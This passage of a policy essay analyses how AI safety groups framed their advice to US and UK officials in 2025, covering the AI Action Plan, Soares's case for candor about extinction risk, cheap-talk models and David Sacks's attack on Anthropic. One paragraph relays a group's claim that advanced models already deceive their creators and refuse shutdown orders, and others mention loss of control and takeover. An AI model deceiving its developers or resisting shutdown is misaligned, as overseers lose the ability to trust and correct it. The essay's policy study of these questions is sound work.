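| Future of Life Institute | Names loss of control but not extinction | Presidential power, national security, jobs, religion | A moratorium on AI that could escape control, off-switches, incident reporting |
| Center for AI Policy | Names loss of control that could kill millions | National security, US leadership | Outside security audits |
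| Institute for Progress | Names neither | US leadership, national security, reliable products | Security conditions on government help, tighter export rules |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Wants AI to "stay under human control" | Terrorism, cyberattacks, theft by rivals, medical progress | Weapons safeguards as a condition of government contracts |
| ControlAI | Names both | Survival, national security | Licensing and a ban on superintelligence |

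Some groups softened their language without softening their demands. Van Beek worked for 20 years for John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, and he wrote for a Republican White House. His opening section is about protecting the presidency from "power loss to an out-of-control AI". He also calls for AI free of ideological agendas and a role for the White House Faith Office, but he still asks for a moratorium, mandatory off-switches and a ban on AI with superhuman powers of persuasion. He mutes his message by leaving out extinction, the concern for which his institute is best known, but he keeps loss of control and presents it as a threat to the president's own power. An official who believed him would have a reason to keep the moratorium even if it slowed American companies, so this translation does much better on the cost test than an appeal to exports would.

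MIRI did nearly the opposite. It named extinction as a risk, then asked for measures that someone unconcerned about extinction could accept. These include more government expertise, coordination with China, and the emergency protocols for AI crises that the Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly 67* highlighted. MIRI was asking for less than it thinks necessary, which is compatible with candor. Its recommendation to maintain American technological leadership is more of a problem. That leadership could be used to bargain for a halt, but an official could easily take the recommendation as support for the race.

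The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) comes closest to a compromise. Its executive summary warns that advanced models already deceive their creators and refuse orders to shut down, and that a total loss of control could quickly kill millions of people. That is far short of extinction, but clearly a much graver concern than fraud. The response then asks for audits by outside experts, which it calls national security audits. The group's press release, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), adds that the measures are essential for American technological leadership.

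ControlAI used the administration's language without softening its proposals or its warning that superintelligence would threaten everyone's survival. In its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), David Kasten compared building human-level AI to building the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, after which "we will all be dead". He proposed licenses for training large models, for running the biggest data centers and for building applications on licensed models. He also argued that narrower AI could deliver the dominance Trump wanted. He flattered Trump's talent for deals by pitching an international agreement as the biggest deal in human history, in which other countries would accept American standards and pay their fair share.

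### What the plan contained

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals in it. The plan's passages on interpretability and evaluation together contain eight recommended actions.

The White House admitted that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. It recommended a research program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. A researcher worried about human extinction could have recommended much the same work. But the White House justified it by military and other high-stakes uses, so an official who relied on that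 justification alone could reasonably end the research once models were dependable enough to deploy.

On evaluation, the White House wanted guidelines for agencies that test AI systems, more research on measurement, places to try systems out safely, and meetings at least twice a year to share what agencies had learned. None of this required developers to submit models or gave anyone power to block a release.

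Biosecurity was the main exception to this preference for voluntary measures. The White House proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers of synthetic genetic material that screen orders and verify customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) had asked the government to keep and strengthen its screening framework, so that a terrorist who got a pathogen's design from an AI model would still struggle to obtain the material. NTI's *Public Comment Response to RFI* also asked for a stronger framework and described safeguards for AI models as critical to American industry's competitiveness. The proposed rule is a real safety measure, but its costs fall on laboratories and their suppliers, not on AI developers.

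The White House rejected or ignored the requests that would have cost AI developers most, including a moratorium, licensing and compulsory audits. That is roughly what the cost test predicts, but it doesn't show that the groups' framing got the cheaper measures into the plan. The Institute for Progress had asked for a large interpretability program run through defense agencies, and the Center for AI Policy wanted faster explainability research at the National Science Foundation. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the plan's research proposals "echo those" it had made. The same passage partly resembles what all three groups requested, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to want reliable AI. To show influence, a group would need evidence such as an early draft, an official's account or wording that only it had used. CeSIA could point to a section it had drafted for UNESCO, but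 a resemblance between one of 10,068 submissions and a plan published four months later is very weak evidence of influence.

### Leicht on the end of the neutral expert

In an essay written after Vance's Paris speech, Anton Leicht argues that new labels will not rescue AI safety policy. In 2023 many politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and were glad to hear from experts. Safety advocates could explain the technology and attach their own warnings. Leicht credits this method with leading Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, to found AISI and hold the first AI safety summit. Advocates could also choose their framing, talking to conservatives about national security and to liberals about restraining big technology companies.

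He thinks this has stopped working for two reasons. Politicians now know more about AI, and overestimate how much they know, so they feel less need for a neutral briefing. They also know who the experts are, and an aide can find out in one search which side an adviser took on SB 1047, California's contested AI safety bill. Republicans associate AI safety with Biden's regulation, and an official who recognizes a proposal the other party made last year will probably reject it, however well the adviser has reworded it.

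Leicht gives the example of an expert who was head of AI safety last year, is head of AI security this year, and goes to Congress with the same worries about open models and loss of control. Someone will ask what has changed, and "security sounds great to Republicans" is not a good answer. Leicht concludes that bipartisan support "has to be bought", meaning that the groups must give up some of their old demands before a new name can signal a real change. He thinks that adding secure data centers and tough export controls to an otherwise unchanged list of demands has already failed.

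The July plan is consistent with his argument. He says that technical proposals can pass quietly if they are cheap, and the plan's research and testing measures are cheap. But his remedy goes much further than muting, because he also suggests reconsidering some positions, including the worry about a race between countries. If a group thinks such a race is how extinction would happen, dropping that worry would mean giving up its main reason for advising governments. If it kept only the demands that competitiveness can support, officials would drop them when they became costly.

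His argument also creates a problem for groups that hope to mute without changing their demands. Muting conceals a belief only from officials who don't already know about it. MIRI states its views in the title of a public research agenda, and anyone can look up the Future of Life Institute before meeting with it. For such groups, leaving the word "extinction" out of a submission may make the first meeting more comfortable, but it hides very little.

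A commenter on Leicht's essay drew a comparison with the American debate in the 1950s over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who wanted a ban on moral grounds found that they had to support nuclear deterrence to have any influence. Their reliance on expertise then became a weakness, because equally qualified scientists doubted that a ban was feasible or worthwhile. Another commenter thought the word "security" could convey the original warning if advocates described AI itself as a potential adversary of the state. Van Beek's description of AI as a threat to the presidency is a version of that idea, and it shows that an adviser can change the language and still warn of the same danger.

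### When the competitiveness reason is sincere

Some groups give competitiveness reasons because they believe them, and some don't think extinction is likely enough to shape their advice. The Institute for Progress, for example, exists to speed up technological progress. It argues that reliable American models will win foreign customers, and nothing in its stated aims suggests that it is holding back a fear that those models will cause human extinction.

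Americans for Responsible Innovation has said openly that it prioritizes biology and cybersecurity because it considers them the areas where an AI catastrophe is most plausible over the next four years. If that is its real judgment, it is being candid when it leads with terrorists and power grids. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), likewise presents managing AI risks as a way to drive American leadership. Researchers at a national security think tank could sincerely believe this.

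Someone who does fear extinction can also sincerely want America to lead. She might think a country a year ahead could spend six months making its systems safe, while a country in a close race could not. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the leading country slowing down. An official who has heard only that leadership is good for industry will want to keep the whole lead, so she has to explain the danger if she wants him to give up six months of it.

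An official can't tell from the written submissions which kind of adviser they are dealing with. The Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister organization, organized a widely signed statement on extinction risk in 2023, yet the Action Fund's published account of its recommendations doesn't mention extinction. The Action Fund asks for chip controls, skilled immigration and better intelligence on foreign AI, which a group with no fear of extinction might also request. An official who read only that account wouldn't learn that some of the people behind it think AI could end human life.

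## Why muted warnings may not be believed

An adviser who leaves out the risk of extinction is betting that officials won't notice, or won't mind if they do. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks this is usually a bad bet. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he told people who worry about AI to say what they believe "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy.

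### Shame and small requests

Soares argues that an official may be unable to judge a claim about superintelligence but can easily see whether the person making it seems embarrassed. If she acts as though it were shameful to believe that AI will kill everyone, he will tend to agree that it is, whereas he is more likely to take the threat seriously if she treats it as obvious and serious. Soares thinks she has good grounds for confidence, since Nobel laureates, the heads of AI companies and the field's most cited researchers have all said there is a real problem.

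He then turns to what she asks for, questioning why people who really believed everyone was going to die would propose a bill about annual reports. He calls this mismatch "fishy" and thinks listeners can often sense it. An official who notices it may decide that she doesn't believe her own warning, or that she wants something she hasn't mentioned.

Advisers may also lose credibility by changing the subject. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, considers advisers who fear superintelligence but talk about job losses or bioterrorism. Such an adviser has to argue that a problem is urgent when she thinks it is secondary. Her arguments will tend to seem slightly off, for the same reasons she ranks the problem second. Soares calls this dishonest, which is too strong for an adviser who says nothing false, but his argument still applies if the official notices that something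 is missing.

Soares's favorite example is a dinner in late 2024 with an elected official. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared that AI would improve itself into a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, and he thought this could start in as little as three years. The guests had muted their views for someone who already shared them. The dinner shows that muting can be unnecessary, but it is weak evidence of how officials who don't already agree would respond to candor.

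### The dispute over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, in Soares's summary. Some of his friends helped draft it, and he advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose rules strong enough to prevent it. The first drafts had what he calls "the faintest of teeth". The legislature removed even those before passing the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it.

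One of the friends concluded that Soares's advice had been dead wrong, because the bill was slightly too controversial and diluting it a little more might have saved it. Soares drew the opposite conclusion from how national politicians talked about AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said it would put the United States behind China, and Vance said it would entrench existing technology companies. Soares took such remarks as evidence that politicians had never understood the bill as a response to an extinction threat, and instead thought established firms were trying to capture the regulation of an ordinary young industry.

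The remarks are weak evidence for this. Neither remark, as Soares quotes it, mentions SB 1047, and a senator who had heard the whole extinction argument and thought it silly could have said the same things. Soares admits that the episode "didn't actually discriminate between our views", since both he and his friend could explain why a mild bill failed. Deciding between their views would require knowing how a blunter or milder bill would have fared, and California tried neither.

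In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that he had wanted a bill designed around the extinction threat, not the same bill with extinction added. He recalls expecting such a bill to be less likely to pass but better for the wider debate, though he allows that this could be hindsight.

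His answer removes part of the disagreement. If the aim was to pass a law, the friend probably has the better case, since Soares also expected his version to do worse. Soares was more concerned with what politicians would learn from the bill, and he thinks they concluded from SB 1047 that annual safety reports could deal with most of the problem. His critic still thought it would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. How much a group should give up for a modest law therefore depends on whether that law makes a stronger one easier or harder to pass later, which SB 1047 can't show because it was vetoed.

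### Five out of seven

Soares's newer evidence is the response to his book, which says outright that superintelligence would kill everyone. Before publication, he and Yudkowsky asked a range of people for endorsements, including, as he recalls, only seven national security professionals. Five of the seven praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they didn't have time.

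In some ways the most useful statement is the qualified one from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He was skeptical that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but he conceded that this might be a failure of imagination and thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. He disagreed with the claim in its bluntest form and was still willing to discuss what to do, whereas advisers who mute their views fear that a blunt claim will end the conversation.

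The seven are a poor sample for several reasons. Soares and Yudkowsky chose whom to approach. People who dislike a book usually decline to endorse it rather than write a hostile blurb, so a polite refusal may hide a bad reaction. The group is also so small that, even if they had picked it at random from all security professionals, five favorable answers would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 29 to 96 percent. Nobody gave a muted version of the book to another seven people, so there is nothing to compare the result with.

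The seven also come from a larger effort whose results, by Soares's own account, were less impressive. Famous people who received cold emails mostly didn't reply. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. But most people with some slight personal connection to the authors offered a solid endorsement. The authors tried to keep a table of all their attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos".

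A commenter complained that the argument relied too heavily on how the authors had collected the blurbs. Someone on the book's side replied that the endorsements would have been surprising even if the authors had cherry-picked them as much as possible. That is a fair reply to the claim that no serious security expert will listen to talk of extinction, since a few good examples are enough to refute it. But those examples don't show that candor works better than muting, which depends on how often each succeeds.

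The endorsers' jobs also matter. The book's website carries statements from six people with security backgrounds, including Shanahan, and identifies none of them as a serving official. They are a retired general, former White House and Homeland Security officials, and a former political adviser to the US commander in Iraq. They know how governments think, but they can praise an alarming book without having to justify it to a superior.

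Serving politicians were more careful. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but by June 2025 none was willing to endorse it publicly. They may only have been telling an author what he wanted to hear, though their praise does suggest that Soares's bluntness hadn't lost him access to them. That access may be enough for an insider who wants an official to change something quietly, but a group that needs votes for a law needs members who will agree publicly.

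A friend of Soares who had helped write SB 1047 advised him on which endorsements would carry most weight in Washington, and told him the endorsements were "slightly breaking" the friend's picture of where the Overton window was. But the friend still wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder, because courage that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

### Timing, tone and courtesy

Another commenter had worked on a report written mostly in 2023, and had met strong resistance to the word "extinction" and even to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI that can do most of what people can). By 2025 he thought that honesty and effectiveness no longer conflicted on this question. Someone else warned that blunt language could become unacceptable again, arguing that Greta Thunberg's "How dare you" speech on climate change had an impact in 2019 but wouldn't be possible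 now.

The cause of the shift in Washington also matters. Soares's critic attributed it almost entirely to AI systems getting better, while Soares gave more of the credit to people who had spent two years presenting blunt arguments and demonstrations to members of Congress. If the critic is right, a group that kept quiet in 2023 lost rather little, because the shift was going to happen anyway. If Soares is right, the groups that muted their views were benefiting from the work of those that didn't, and the shift would have come sooner if more of them had spoken up.

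Another objection was that people dislike it when someone treats a contentious claim as obvious, because they suspect the speaker thinks they are stupid. The commenter who raised this would state his concerns plainly but make clear which ones he expects to be harder to accept. For instance, "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the claim that an AI might want to take what people have. Soares agreed that nobody should condescend or pretend to find something obvious when they don't. He thinks the more common mistake is to give an official a vague, hesitant answer. People do this when they are torn between a 25 percent and a 90 percent chance of disaster, even though they are quite sure that the race to superintelligence is reckless.

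But an adviser can decline to call for a halt and still be candid. One participant puts the risk at around 25 percent and believes that a badly designed halt could make many possible futures worse. He compared calls to stop AI with Iranian leftists' calls to end the Shah's regime. The leftists had a point about the regime, but a great deal depended on what replaced it. Soares's test is whether an adviser has conveyed the heart of the problem and how dire she thinks it is. An adviser who puts the risk at 25 percent can pass that test, as long as she says so.

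There is also some evidence that the safer topic isn't always more persuasive. A commenter who had spent about a year at PauseAI once believed that people who joined over other issues would later come to care about extinction risk. The organizers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The commenter now wants PauseAI to put extinction risk first in everything it does. This is one campaigner's experience with the public, and ministers may respond differently.

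Soares is less combative than his word "cowardly" suggests. He uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which he says is completely compatible with politeness. An adviser can tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree with her, offer to go through her reasons whenever he likes, and suggest that meanwhile "we can work together in areas where our interests overlap." Charbel's useful assistant would do much the same work for the senator, but Soares would have the adviser state her fear first.

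This also limits the argument about fishiness. One commenter pointed out that nobody is suspicious of a person who wants to stop most carbon emissions and also supports subsidies for solar power. Asking for annual reports needn't look odd either, as long as the adviser has said she thinks they fall far short.

### Cheap talk

An official can have good reason to discount advice even if he has never caught the adviser hiding anything. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't. She sends him a message, he acts on it, and his action affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk when the message costs nothing to send and he can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender then reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, her messages are more informative when their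 preferences are more similar.

Suppose that the danger from a new AI model is somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the adviser knows it. The official wants restrictions exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the adviser wants them stricter by 0.1. If the official took the adviser's numbers at face value, she would say 0.6 when the danger was 0.5. If he subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add 0.2 instead, so exact numbers would soon become useless.

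A cruder message can still be credible. Suppose she says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. He responds with restrictions in the middle of the range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 0.3, she would like restrictions of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below that point she prefers his response to "low", and above it she prefers his response to "high", so she has no reason to mislead him. The further apart their aims are, the fewer such categories she can credibly use.

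| How much stricter the adviser wants the rules | Levels of danger she can credibly distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0 | All of them |
| 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so her message tells him nothing |

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that a sender can reveal everything she knows when both sides want the same thing, but her advice carries no information when their interests are completely opposed. A safety adviser and an opportunity-first official are somewhere in between. Both want to stay alive, but he will accept more risk than she will for the sake of growth. When an election or a change of policy widens that gap, her advice carries less information even if her memos stay the same.

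The official discounts a candid adviser too, and may discount her more if she openly wants a halt, so this isn't simply an argument for candor. Framing her advice around competitiveness can be a reasonable response, because it signals that she shares his aims. But if he finds out that she doesn't, he has to revise his view of how far apart they are and reconsider everything she told him while he thought they were close.

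*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which people can lie freely, with models in which they can withhold information but not lie. An adviser who mutes her views is closer to the second case, where silence is informative. If an official assumes that experts mention their worst fear, he will conclude from a briefing on fraud and cyberattacks that she fears nothing worse. He will then believe something she thinks is badly wrong, even though she told him nothing false.

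### What a late warning is worth

An example with invented numbers shows the effect on a later warning. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a real danger of extinction, or odds of 1 to 9. His adviser always says what she believes. She would warn him in 90 percent of cases if the danger were real and in 10 percent if it weren't. Her warning is therefore nine times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it multiplies his odds by nine, making them 9 to 9, or a 50 percent chance.

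Now suppose he learns that she tailors her statements to her audience. Her warning might reflect new evidence, or it might mean she thinks the political moment is right. He now expects that she would warn him in 60 percent of cases if the danger were real and in 30 percent if it weren't. The ratio has fallen to two, so the odds become 2 to 9, and his belief rises only to about 18 percent.

| What the official thinks of the adviser | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
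|---|---|---|
| She says what she believes | 50% | 1% |
| She tailors what she says | 18% | 6% |
| She warns of extinction whatever the evidence | 10% | Not applicable |

The column for silence shows a harm that the adviser may not notice at the time. While the official still trusts her completely, a briefing that omits extinction lowers his belief from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If she later gives him a full-strength warning and he still trusts her just as much, his belief only returns to 10 percent.

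The warning from the adviser who tailors advice raises his belief by 8 percentage points, whereas a trusted adviser's would have raised it by 40. The warning therefore keeps about a fifth of its weight, far below the 60 percent at which waiting broke even in the earlier calculation. Other advisers could make up some of the loss, since three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of two, would together raise his belief to 47 percent. But if the three groups share funders and talk to one another every week, he should count their warnings as not much more than one.

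The argument depends on how far the ratio falls, and nobody has measured that. It might hardly fall if the official sees the adviser's earlier reticence as ordinary tact. A late warning could even be unusually persuasive, because an adviser who has been calm for years and is suddenly frightened seems to have learned something. But that works only if the official thinks she wasn't frightened before. If she always was, her warning is more persuasive because she has let him believe that she changed her mind.

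She can protect herself fairly easily by saying at the first meeting that she has more serious worries and would be glad to explain them whenever he wants. Then he won't discover later that she hid them. Some officials will never ask, and they will know less than they should, but they won't have been misled.

### Warnings that don't come true

The last row of the table applies to some of the loudest campaigners. If an official thinks a campaigner would warn of extinction whatever the evidence, her warning leaves his estimate at 10 percent, even if she is completely sincere. Warnings can also be less persuasive when people remember earlier ones that did not come true.

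Tornado forecasters have studied this problem because they issue many warnings and can count how many were wrong. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different rates of false alarms. Where false alarms had been more common, otherwise similar tornadoes killed and injured more people. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of warnings that were false alarms increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. The paper also estimates that forecasters couldn't save lives just by warning more freely, because the extra false alarms would cancel the benefit.

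A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in total in the southeastern United States. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents believed the warnings were more accurate than that, and their impressions didn't vary with their county's actual record. A county's false alarm rate also didn't predict whether people took shelter. The earlier result deserves somewhat more weight on what people do in an emergency, because it rests on deaths and injuries rather than survey answers. But the later study makes it doubtful that people keep a careful count of false alarms and trust warnings less as the count grows.

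Officials who deal with AI may keep better track of failed warnings than tornado-zone residents do, because opponents of regulation point the failures out to them. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, declared in a post that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the post in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks wrote that these narratives had predicted a rapid take-off in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models were performing at similar levels, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different specialties.

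Sacks had a reasonable point against anyone who had predicted that one model would soon pull far ahead. His point is much weaker against the extinction warning itself, because several companies could reach superintelligence at about the same time and all fail to control it. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he also conceded the race was highly dynamic and the situation could change. Still, in August 2025, a failed prediction about the pace of AI gave a senior official a reason to dismiss the whole subject.

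The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a similar worry, though he doubts that today's systems are close to AGI. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he warns of a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI arrives. He also thinks melodrama about AGI draws attention away from existing harms such as cybercrime and misinformation.

These costs come mostly from overconfidence, which candor doesn't require. Someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance of extinction over the next decade is being candid if she says 10 percent. Her estimate implies about a 99 percent chance that humanity survives a given year, so surviving one is hardly evidence against her. Someone who predicts disaster by a particular date, however, will look wrong when the date passes. Officials may not remember the difference, and an opponent has an incentive to obscure it. A candid group can at least state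 its probability and conditions in its first memo, so it can point to them later.

### Sacks and Anthropic

Anthropic's experience suggests that moderation doesn't reliably earn trust. The company builds frontier AI and agreed with much of what the Trump administration was doing. Yet on 14 October 2025 Sacks accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when a firm bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by getting the government to adopt rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sacks also said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups.

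Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, found the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later Dario Amodei, its chief executive, rebutted the charge and aligned himself with Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks then widened his accusations, and by November he was attributing public dislike of AI to a billion-dollar effort by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

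The episode shows that a moderate position doesn't protect a group from suspicion, but it doesn't test whether muted warnings are believed, because Clark hadn't muted his. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) points out that Sacks was responding to an essay in which Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Clark calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Anthropic is also a business that could profit from rules its smaller rivals would struggle to meet, so a charge of regulatory capture is easier to believe about it than about a nonprofit with nothing to sell.

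Soares could say that Clark was attacked because he combined frightening language with modest policies, and an official who sees that mismatch looks for a hidden motive. A defender of muting could reply that Clark's frankness provoked the attack. The cheap talk model fits both readings. Once Sacks had decided that Anthropic's aims were very different from his own, he could treat anything Clark said about fear as part of the company's strategy.

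Richard Ngo thinks this kind of suspicion would arise whatever the groups said. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, written while he worked at OpenAI, he argues that the AI safety community tends to increase its own power by raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, and trying to find positions for people who share its concerns. He doesn't accuse anyone of bad motives, and he grants that getting anything done takes some power. But outsiders can't check motives, so they look at who would gain influence from a proposal and resist it on those grounds, however good the stated reasons are. He recommends work that people are less likely to see as a bid for power, such as informing the public. By that standard, private access to three or four officials is among the things most likely to look suspicious, even if the adviser's memos are mild.

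## Whether cooperation lends legitimacy to acceleration

Officials may distrust a safety group's motives and still find its cooperation useful. The charge that this cooperation lends legitimacy to acceleration contains three claims, and any one of them could be true of a group without the others.

One claim is that advisers endorse the policy. To show this, a critic would need statements in which a group approves of acceleration itself, not just the testing or research that came with it.

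A critic could also argue that advisers make acceleration easier for a government to defend, whether or not they approve of it. To support this, the critic would need to find officials answering doubts about safety by pointing to the groups they consulted or the experts they employ. Evidence that this worked, such as a skeptical legislator dropping an objection, would strengthen the case.

The critic may also claim that the groups supply the language governments use to justify acceleration. Showing this takes evidence about timing as well as wording, because a group that repeats what officials were already saying did not supply their justification.

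The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the renaming of AISI five months earlier both offer a chance to test these claims.

### Reactions to the Action Plan

Many safety advocates had expected the Action Plan to ignore the dangers of AI. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reports that almost everyone its writer spoke to was pleasantly surprised. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the plan "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute thought parts of it were a step in the right direction, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with a lot of it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said people liked it because it reflected an awareness that safety and innovation don't conflict.

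Kleinman also called the White House's AI Action Plan a missed opportunity to talk about loss of control, and Carson objected to its targeting of state AI laws. In *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, MacKenzie likened that targeting to the moratorium the group had opposed. MacKenzie also listed seven of the group's proposals that the White House had included, from export controls to interpretability research.

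Anthropic is an AI developer, not a safety group, but it often argues for safety measures. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, it praised the plan's support for faster data center permits, government use of AI, interpretability research and CAISI's testing. It also wanted a national standard requiring developers to report publicly on their safety testing. It criticized the administration for letting Nvidia sell H20 chips to China, and it opposed blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act.

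Groups that work on civil rights and corporate power were much harsher. Before the plan's release, a coalition that included the AI Now Institute attacked it as the work of technology billionaires. The Center for Democracy and Technology found some good in the plan but called it "highly unbalanced" in a statement collected in *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025).

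| Who | Praised | Criticized | Quoted in the White House's list of endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Biosecurity, interpretability research, testing, incident response | Pressure on states with AI laws | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Parts of the plan | Silence on loss of control | No |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Much of the plan | Nothing that Transformer reported | No |
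| LawAI | Recognition that safety and innovation are compatible | Nothing that Transformer reported | No |
| Anthropic | Data centers, government adoption, interpretability research, testing | Lack of transparency rules, chip sales to China | Yes, without most of its criticism |
| AI Now Institute and its coalition | Nothing | Influence of large technology companies | No |

None of the four safety nonprofits endorsed acceleration. They praised particular measures, most of which they had wanted for years. Carson came closest to endorsing the whole plan when he said it was ultimately "about increasing oversight of AI systems" while keeping a hands-off approach to strict regulation. He made it sound more like a safety policy than the White House had. The plan's introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces, opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance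 in AI.

The claim does fit Anthropic, which welcomed faster data center construction and wider government use of AI, and had a commercial interest in both. Amodei later recalled that the Department of War awarded the company a two-year, $200 million agreement in the same month.

The evidence on whether safety groups' cooperation gives governments political cover is mixed. The day after the plan came out, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected about fifty endorsements. Most came from companies and trade associations, including Meta, Palantir, the National Mining Association and American Beverage. None came from an AI safety nonprofit, although Carson's remark about oversight was already public and would have suited the list. This was an obvious place to use safety groups' approval if officials thought it would reassure anyone.

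The White House kept the opening praise from Anthropic's statement and its closing hope for "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and strong export controls, but cut everything in between. Someone reading the list would learn that a company known for warning about AI supported the plan, but not that it objected to the chip sales or wanted transparency rules. In the American record, this is the clearest case of support giving the government political cover, and it involved a developer's statement.

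Taking part in the consultation may also have helped the government a little. In one of the endorsements, Teresa Carlson of the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of an investment firm, called the process "inclusive" because her institute had submitted views on behalf of startups. A response from a safety group made that description slightly more believable, whether or not anyone in the White House read the response.

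Journalists can also lend a plan legitimacy. Transformer wrote that the administration had produced a plan that both AI safety groups and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen could support. The writer was judging it against very low expectations, and added that it was inadequate and that companies still had no obligation to test their models. But readers who see the praise quoted elsewhere can easily mistake it for ordinary praise.

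These statements can't show whether the groups' approval made anyone more willing to accept the plan. Finding out would take an experiment in which one group reads about the plan with Carson's statement, another with only the industry endorsements, and a third with no endorsements. The effect might be tiny among voters, few of whom have heard of these organizations, and larger among congressional staff who know that Carson usually asks for more regulation.

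The claim about justification is the weakest. Trump made AI dominance national policy in January 2025, two months before the groups sent in their advice. They borrowed the language of leadership from him, sometimes to argue against his decisions. Anthropic, for instance, wrote that selling H20 chips to China would "squander an opportunity to extend American AI dominance". The White House did reprint the company's sentence about "the urgent actions needed to sustain American leadership", which added a cautious developer's endorsement to its own language. That may have strengthened a justification the administration already had.

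In October, Amodei answered Sacks's accusations partly by citing the praise as proof of how much Anthropic agreed with the administration.

### The renamed institute

Endorsement is harder to find in the British case. The AI Now Institute criticized the turn toward security. AISI's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year (Beaumont, 2025). But he is a government official who had joined only a few months before, so his remark is weak evidence of how the institute's staff or outside groups felt about the new name.

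But the British government used the institute as cover more openly than the White House used any nonprofit. In December 2025 AISI published its first public overview of what frontier models can do. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promises that the institute's work will give the public "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development". It also says the government prefers to let regulators respond to particular uses of AI rather than adopt "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". In July 2025 Kyle had said that ministers were preparing a consultation on an AI bill, and Transformer's writer thought he had first heard of that consultation more than a year earlier. The government therefore used the institute's testing as evidence of responsibility while legislation was slow to arrive. It would have had less evidence to cite if the institute's experts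 had resigned over the new name.

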